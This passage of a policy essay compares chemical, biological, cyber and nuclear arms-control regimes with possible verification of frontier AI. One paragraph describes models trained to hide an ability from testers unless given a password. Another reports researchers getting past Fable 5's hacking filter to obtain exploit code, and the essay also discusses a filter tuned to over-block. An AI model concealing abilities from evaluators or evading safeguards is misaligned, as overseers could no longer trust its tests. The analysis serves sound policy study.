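For those, the treaty provides challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. But no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, in 2023 (OPCW, 2024), or in 2024. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

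### What the inspectors destroyed and what they missed

Nuclear arms control has achieved nothing comparable to chemical disarmament. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The treaty allowed ten years for destroying them, but it took 26. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023 (OPCW (2023)). Members had also demolished 74 weapons factories and converted another 23 to peaceful work.

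However, inspectors could count only what they found themselves or what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 26 sites, according to the Associated Press (2026). Inspectors kept finding gaps, and Syria amended its declaration 20 times, admitting to another weapons factory, four research sites and work on six more agents. Meanwhile, Bashar al-Assad's government repeatedly gassed its own people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, according to the think tank FDD (2025).

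After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government promised to help inspectors, who then found a large undeclared cache of chemical weapons (Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026)). According to the United Nations, the weapons included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). The head of the OPCW (2025) had said that Assad's officials "continuously, but unsuccessfully, tried to mislead" the inspectors. That is partly right, since the inspectors never accepted the declaration as complete, but they didn't find the bombs until Syria had a government that wanted them to.

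Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which is not on any of the lists because waterworks everywhere need it. Using it as a weapon was just as illegal as using sarin, but no inspector could have removed all the chlorine from Syria.

There have been violations elsewhere too. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State fired mustard gas at the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. Dutch military intelligence reported in July 2025 that Russian troops were using chloropicrin, a choking gas that farmers use to fumigate soil, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches (IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025)). OPCW laboratories had earlier found tear gas in samples that Ukraine collected from a trench. In October 2025, the head of the OPCW reminded members that its inspectorate can open an investigation into such reports only if a member asks (OPCW (2025)).

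The treaty worked very well with states that had decided to give up their weapons and wanted proof that others were doing the same, but much less well with a government that was prepared to lie and could tolerate being caught.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by its purpose. It prohibits germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective uses. But it has no lists or inspectors. Members agreed in the 1980s to exchange information every year, though many don't. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries, including Russia, can veto an investigation.

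The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s, did much of the work and also made some real medicines. At Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, an anthrax factory shared a site with a maker of pesticides and fertiliser.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. American and British experts visited several sites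 in the early 1990s and saw equipment that looked suspicious, but their hosts had a peaceful explanation for nearly all of it.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added checks. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required governments to declare their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants, and to accept visits to them, with fuller investigations if another member suspected a violation. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence and trade secrets. American drug companies had also opposed random visits. The talks collapsed, and negotiators have not produced another draft since.

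A Pentagon experiment from about the same time supports both sides of that dispute. A small team bought commercial equipment for about $1.6 million, built a germ factory in the Nevada desert and made harmless bacteria in it, partly to find out whether anybody would notice. If American intelligence could miss such a plant at home, foreign inspectors would probably miss one abroad. But building the plant in secret also gave the American government its own reason to keep inspectors away.

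### Why germs are harder to inspect than gas

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have tried to explain, using two variables, why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. If it is low, treaty members need more inspections to catch cheating. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is high, inspectors will see secrets unrelated to the treaty, so states are reluctant to let them in.

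Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Kind of technology | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | States reached agreements |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Many agreements, checked by spying or limited inspections |
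| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

They call the bottom row a "dead zone". The only treaty in that row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for the theory because nobody can verify compliance.

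Missiles show that peaceful and hostile uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch pads, and the Soviet Union refused inspections that might have made it possible to distinguish them. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown bigger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell the difference from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

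The theory is less convincing on the difference between chemicals and germs. Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the narrow row because armies have few uses for poison gas, although the civilian chemical industry is enormous. But they describe biological weapons as equally specialised. The difference is probably that peaceful and hostile uses are even harder to tell apart for germs than for chemicals, which a scale with only "high" and "low" can't show.

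Peaceful and hostile uses are easier to tell apart for chemicals than for germs, mainly because of quantity. An army needs tonnes of gas, and the chemical treaty's definition of a weapons factory leaves out plants that can make less than a tonne a year. Germs multiply, so a government can destroy its whole stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a vial after they leave. Inspectors therefore can't check the stock against records as they do with plutonium. Defensive research also looks like weapons research, because scientists usually need the germ to test a vaccine against it.

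Samples are also more sensitive in biology. At a chemical plant, the two sides can agree that the inspectors will test only for the presence of listed chemicals. A drug company's specially bred microbe may be its main trade secret, and anyone who leaves with a living sample can grow more.

Timing also mattered. The Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors in 1972 but had accepted them by the late 1980s, when negotiators were working on the chemical treaty. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it pressed less for verification than it would have for a weapon it still relied on. With only two treaties to compare, nobody can say exactly how much of the difference is due to biology and how much to politics.

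### The influenza papers

Both treaties permit peaceful research, including research whose results might help an attacker. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers about versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. At the time, nearly 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus hardly ever spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could come to spread more easily. The American government had helped pay for the work.

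That December a panel advising the American government, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The panel could not enforce its advice, but the journals held the papers back. In March 2012 the panel reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

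The panel had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly than many people had assumed, and that the details might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. It had also found that redaction made sense only if flu researchers around the world could still get the missing pages, and that nobody had a workable system for deciding who should have them or for stopping recipients from passing copies on. A meeting at the World Health Organization had reached the same conclusion in February.

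The Dutch government tried another approach, claiming that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export of dual-use technology and needed a licence. Fouchier applied under protest, and officials granted the licence in April 2012. His employer still challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013, holding that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside because the employer already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from the case. That left open whether a scientist needs permission to send such a paper to a journal.

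An AI company that keeps its weights private could avoid the panel's practical problem by letting vetted virologists use the model without giving them a copy they might pass on.

### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

Suppose an inspector visits a data centre where 29,000 chips are training a model. The inspector can tell from the power supply and network traffic that a very large training run is under way, but not whether the model is for designing vaccines or viruses, and the developer may well be training one that could do either. The training data would be more informative. If the developer had removed everything about dangerous viruses, that would be a good sign, as it was when Moonshot removed hacking data from its model. But training data are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a military laboratory would refuse to show them at all.

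The finished model is easier to examine, because testers can measure what it can do, much as a laboratory tests a chemical sample. Unlike sarin in a sample, however, a model's ability can be hidden from testers. Researchers have trained models to show an ability only after the user types a password. An inspector who can retrain the model will often uncover such an ability, but retraining requires much more access than asking the model questions.

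Uses are the hardest to judge. A company that serves a model over the internet can read its customers' requests, but it often can't tell the purpose of a single request, such as one for a persuasive email. It may learn more from a long series of requests. If a user runs an open-weight model on a private computer, an inspector can't see any of the requests.

How well inspectors can tell permitted AI work from forbidden work therefore depends on the rule. Nobody could verify a ban on training models "for hostile purposes". Inspectors could come much closer to verifying a rule that developers must declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, because large clusters are visible and the rule doesn't mention purpose. The chemical treaty works similarly. It bans chemicals based on their purpose, but its inspectors mostly check lists, quantities and equipment.

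### Would a chemical convention for AI work?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and states won't let foreigners study software used throughout their armed forces and economies. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, adds that inspectors could count and destroy chemical stockpiles, but algorithms leave few physical traces.

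The chemical treaty's protections for secrets would hinder inspections of data centres. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the pipes and tanks, but at a data centre they would see only rows of running computers.

States also had less to lose by giving up gas. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to limit it. It says that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states might ban or regulate particular uses.

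The prediction about the dead zone goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states have had little reason to limit them by treaty. Much of AI belongs in this category. Their 29 cases therefore include no technology closely resembling AI, and they can't show what would happen if states badly wanted to control such a technology.

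A more hopeful view is that AI could be inspected much as chemical plants are. In 2024 the OPCW spent 2,223 inspector-days inspecting 200 industrial plants. If 20 companies in the world could train frontier models, the same effort would give each of them about 111 inspector-days a year. An AI treaty could also borrow the legal design of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could ban developing or using AI to cause mass death, whatever the method. It could list the abilities that need checking, as the convention's schedules list chemicals, and let members update the list without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. Companies would declare large training runs and admit inspectors.

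Inspectors could also adopt the chemical laboratories' practice of answering only yes or no. The company and the inspectors might agree on a sealed computer that tests a model for a listed ability and reports only whether the model passed. The inspectors would still need proof that the company had not substituted a different model. Rivals accept routine visits when they can manage the risk to their secrets. China had its 500th chemical industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

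This hopeful answer depends on dangerous models needing large training runs. As long as they do, a frontier developer resembles a big chemical plant, which has to be declared because it is too large to hide. A copied file of weights is more like a vial of germs, since its owner can delete it before an inspection and restore it afterwards from a backup disk. If a model that could help a novice make viruses could be trained on a few hundred chips, inspectors would face the problem that the negotiators failed to solve in 2001.

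Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states that can't verify what others possess should agree on how to behave instead. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for gas by banning its use in war but not its stockpiling. Vaynman and Volpe admit that under such agreements, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a fake video or a disabled website, but it would be a poor way to deal with a contagious virus.

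## Can hacking tools be restricted without disarming defenders?

Governments have already tried to control one kind of software weapon. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its list. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that the control was aimed at the spyware that companies sell to governments. A control takes effect in a member country only when that country writes it into its own law, because the arrangement isn't a treaty.

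### A definition that caught the defenders

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) quotes and criticises the definition of "intrusion software", which had two conditions. The software's makers had to have designed or modified it to hide from monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that it ran instructions from outside.

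Spyware meets both conditions, but harmless software can too. A tool that repairs a running program makes that program follow new instructions from outside, and may have to get past the computer's protections to do it. The Internet Governance Project's *Wassenaar turning arms control into software control* (2015) found the same techniques in antivirus products, operating systems and games.

The negotiators controlled the products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who flew abroad with an infected laptop would then have been exporting it. But defenders use the controlled products too, since a company has to hire somebody to attack its network to learn whether the network can withstand an attack.

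The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published its draft of the American rule in May 2015. The Government Contractor noted that officials expected it to cover products for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's network with permission. According to The Christian Science Monitor, information about how to make or analyse intrusion software would also have needed a licence.

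That last requirement alarmed researchers most. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," the Dartmouth computer scientist Sergey Bratus said in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015). An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and a software company may not believe the flaw matters until somebody has written one. A useful warning therefore contains much of what an attacker would want to know. An American researcher might have needed a licence before telling a German company how to exploit a flaw in its own product.

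Japan had already adopted the controls. In the autumn of 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the Japanese rules made it legally difficult to handle the flaws that researchers were to reveal there for manufacturers to fix. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reports that the Commerce Department had dropped the American draft by September.

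The United States then asked the other members to change the text, which they did in December 2017. They limited the control on products that operate or communicate with intrusion software to products used for its "command and control". They also exempted information shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, along with tools that only install updates and do so with the owner's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the revised controls into American rules in October 2021, and they took effect the following March. Most sales need no licence, but the rules are stricter for government buyers in countries such as China and Russia. An exporter also needs a licence if it has reason to know that the buyer will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission.

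### Why the owner's permission matters

In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) explains that the negotiators went wrong in 2013 when they tried to define a class of software by what it can do, so that nobody would have to judge what its users intended. This approach often works for hardware.

Suppose a bank hires a security firm to break into its network, and the next week a thief uses the same program to break in the same way. The only relevant difference is that the bank agreed to the first break-in, and nobody could learn that by examining the program. Chemical inspectors face a similar problem with phosgene, which has both industrial and military uses, but they can at least ask why an artillery depot has ten tonnes of it. Quantity doesn't help distinguish the security firm from the thief, because each needs only one copy of the program.

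The later text therefore relies on facts about people, such as who the buyer is, why somebody is sharing the information and whether the network's owner has agreed. An exporter can check some of these by asking to see the security firm's contract with the bank. Such a rule still depends on exporters being honest and knowing their customers, and a programmer who posts a tool online does not know who will use it. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the debate and found many problems of definition still unsolved.

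How well export licensing works also depends on which sales the issuing government chooses to block. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists but isn't a member, licensed the export of the spyware Pegasus, and foreign governments used it against journalists and dissidents.

### How big a jump Mythos was

Anthropic also chose among users when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the whole model to organisations it trusted instead of trying to define which uses were dangerous. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank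 IAPS, calls this selective release "differential access".

Sceptics suspected that a company was exaggerating the danger of a product it had to sell. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that an attacker needs and that people often confuse: finding a flaw in software, and writing an exploit for a flaw that somebody has already found.

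The evidence is strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because the first comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

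It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

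Elsewhere, Mythos raised false alarms less often than earlier models did. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because Mythos can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Bratus's point about proof therefore applies to Mythos too. The ability to write exploits makes Mythos dangerous to release, but it also makes its bug reports more reliable, so Anthropic couldn't remove it without making the model less useful to defenders.

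The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the largest improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. However, Quinn reports that the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It is therefore unclear how much damage an early public release would have done, although many hospitals and small businesses aren't well defended.

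### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching flaws, and it expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

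Later figures support its concern about patching. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but even if the true number of fixes were ten times higher, more than half of the flaws would still have been open.

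Large companies can do much better. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, though its customers still had to install the fixes. But much of the world's open-source software depends on a few volunteers, who can't keep up if they receive fifty times as many reports from a model.

The figures on attacks are harder to interpret. Clubic reported that the number of recorded flaws in all software had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of them. Because that share stayed the same while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. But defenders know about a flaw once it is recorded, so if attackers had been secretly using some of these flaws for years, recording them was an improvement.

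### A filter for everybody else

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a slightly stronger model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had filters to detect dangerous hacking requests. A week earlier the company had written that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to give the public such hacking abilities. It gave up precision to release Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

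The filter has the same problem as the 2013 definition, because a request to find the flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. But its mistakes are much less serious. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers it, while an exporter who misread the Wassenaar rules could have gone to prison. Anthropic can also adjust the filter within days, whereas the Wassenaar members took four years to amend their text.

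Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. This led the Commerce Department to issue an order on 12 June, under which Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

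That test is the company's own, but it asks the right question. A trick that gets past a filter matters only if it gives an attacker something that isn't available elsewhere. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score such tricks on four things:

- how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how much skill and effort an attacker still needs
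- how easily other people could learn the trick

The Amazon finding would presumably have scored close to zero on the first.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. Johnson reports in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* that defenders had already been complaining that the old filter interrupted their routine work. Because the government was alarmed by something that any model could do, defenders who use Fable 5 now have a worse tool, while attackers can still do the same thing with the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also plans to expand its verification programme so that more vetted organisations face fewer restrictions, which is a better approach because, like the 2017 amendments, it takes into account who is asking.

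### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that was supposed to settle how the government would deal with such models. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly design secret tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then volunteer to give the government access to them for up to 30 days.

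The 30 days come before the model's release to "other trusted partners", so the government would see it before the banks and software companies that are supposed to use it for defence. The order doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before the public does. Officials would help the developer choose the partners.

Under another clause, this section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

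Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS, he told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in Lawfare which models it covered and who had seen it.

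### Too weak or already too much

The order is weak in that a developer can decline to take part. It also tests only for hacking, so it would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at designing biological viruses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to trusting AI on the basis of "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Because the tests are secret and the framework is unpublished, outsiders have little besides such faith to go on.

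The NSA's part in the testing creates another difficulty. The NSA knows more about hacking than any other American agency, but its job includes breaking into foreign computers. It would get an early look at models that find flaws, and it may prefer to leave some of those flaws unfixed, much as it preferred weak encryption abroad in the 1990s. It also helps run the clearinghouse that is supposed to get flaws fixed.

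The opposite complaint is that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary form. A company that considered refusing would remember that Anthropic had to switch Fable off for all its customers three days after launch, even though it had let the government test the model's safeguards before release. The government could also use its role in choosing partners to reward friendly companies.

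Review takes time from defenders as well. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If an open developer keeps to its own schedule, a 30-day hold on a closed model uses up between a seventh and a quarter of defenders' head start. Losing that much time is reasonable if the review catches a serious problem, but it is a lot to lose for a test that mostly confirms what the company has already measured.

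The two complaints are compatible. The order gives officials too little power to stop a reckless developer who ignores them, and it exposes a cooperative developer to decisions made without published standards. Even the government's power to issue the June directive was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that officials cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, then applied it to every foreigner. The same officials had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In the government's favor, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) points out that export controls have always covered software as well as goods. A user challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

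Binding rules with published limits, such as the mandatory testing that Dario Amodei proposes, would address much of both complaints. Congress had passed no such rules by early December, though a bipartisan discussion draft had circulated in June. New York and California have laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026), but no federal rule required developers to get permission before releasing one.

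### Who decided who got access

In April Anthropic, rather than any government, chose which partners could use Mythos and set the terms. It could have sold the model to everyone, so Project Glasswing began as private restraint. The project is good evidence about whether staged access can work, but not about whether a state could impose it on an unwilling company.

That changed in June. After the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic could not restore a group of American organisations' access to Mythos 5 until the government approved it on 26 June, and it was still negotiating with officials over its foreign partners when the order ended. For those weeks the state decided who could use the model, which is public control by any ordinary standard, even though no statute provided for it.

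Anthropic and the government had different priorities in choosing who got access. Anthropic had just extended it to more than 15 countries, while the government restored it to Americans first. An export rule naturally treats foreigners as the danger, but a hospital in Denmark may run the same software as one in Ohio, and a flaw that a Danish engineer finds and reports gets fixed for both. Anthropic's choices were also biased. Its launch partners included Amazon and Google, which had both invested billions of dollars in it, although any sensible list of organisations that maintain the world's software would include them anyway.

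### What would show that staged access helps

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether staged access works, because a flaw becomes harmless only when people have installed the fix. For each flaw, researchers need to know when a defender found it, when a patch came out, when most users installed the patch and when an attacker first exploited the flaw. Staged access has helped if more users install patches before the first attack than would have without staged access.

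It is hard to know what would have happened without staged access. Project Glasswing allows a rough comparison, because some organisations got Mythos in April, others in June and many not at all. If staged access helps, attacks on the April group's software should have fallen relative to attacks on the June group's during those two months. But Anthropic chose the first partners because their software is important, which also makes it attractive to attackers, so researchers would have to compare each group with its own record from before April.

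A more direct test would use the open-weight models that have since caught up. Researchers could run one on the April versions of popular programs, record every flaw it finds, and check how many remain in the current versions. Suppose it finds 200 flaws in a web server's April version, and 160 of them are fixed in the current version. If 60% of the machines running the server have the current version, most of the flaws were fixed on those machines during the delay, and perhaps none were fixed on the other 40%. Researchers would also have to subtract the fixes that would have happened anyway, which they could estimate from how quickly the same programmers fixed flaws in 2025.

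If the test showed that fixes existed but few people had installed them, a longer delay before release would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on updating old machines. If the programmers hadn't written the fixes yet, they would need more time or help. The Treasury's clearinghouse is well placed to collect this information, since it will coordinate both the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but the order doesn't require it to publish it.

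## Will rival states accept control and check each other? The Baruch Plan and later treaties

Neither American tests and staged releases nor Chinese rules bind AI developers in the other country. Each government therefore has a reason not to restrain its own companies, because the other country's might pull ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. They discussed a more drastic solution than anything governments have negotiated over AI.

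### An owner instead of an inspector

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. They were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first tried to design a system of inspections, but unanimously concluded that inspections alone would not work.

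Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, gave several reasons why inspection alone would not work. Many of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owner intended. Guarding a single enrichment plant might take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good engineers would not want the dreary work. Inspectors who did no research themselves would fall behind, and would struggle to find a factory that used a principle they did not know. A country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

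The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run the dangerous activities, which were mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and studying atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the safe ones, such as medical research with radioactive tracers. Violations would then be easy to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a "red light", whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a country's mine was really for peaceful use. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would gain much of an advantage.

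This change in the law was clever because inspectors would no longer have to tell peaceful uses from hostile ones. But it relied on the physical fact that every practical route to a bomb began with uranium. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

The plan also relied on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, which would leave it useful for power but not for bombs. They conceded that a skilled team could reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticised them for depending on it. An AI developer who removes dangerous abilities from a model before publishing its weights is attempting something similar, and the protection lasts only until somebody restores those abilities.

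### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, and Baruch did not want to be just a messenger for the consultants. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch kept the Authority, but he added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and barred the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to escape it. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

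Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that neither side "budged an inch" in the next six months. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted its report in favour of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it was effectively dead. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

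### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. One was the order of its steps. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of uranium, including the Soviet Union's, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The order in Gromyko's proposal was just as lopsided, because the Americans would have had to disarm before they could know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

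The veto issue probably mattered least, although it got most of the attention. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could do little except threaten war, and they could do that without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

Secrecy made the Americans overconfident. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, controlled most of the information about it and used this to win arguments. He convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last for many years, which gave the government little reason to bargain it away. Secrecy rules kept scientists who disagreed from saying so. The armed forces didn't know much either. In January 1946 their planners asked for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the country had only about seven.

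Inspection was an even harder problem. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme, and Stalin did not want foreigners travelling around the country anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

Meanwhile, the two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and news of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. Stalin and his foreign minister followed the UN talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up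 building a bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think international control would have needed a very different world, in which at least one of these things was true:

- The Soviet Union was willing to be the junior power, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries' interests clashed less in Europe and Asia.
- They were equal in both atomic and ordinary forces, so that they could accept equal limits.
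- Their leaders cared far more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States had stopped the Soviet programme by attacking it or threatening to.

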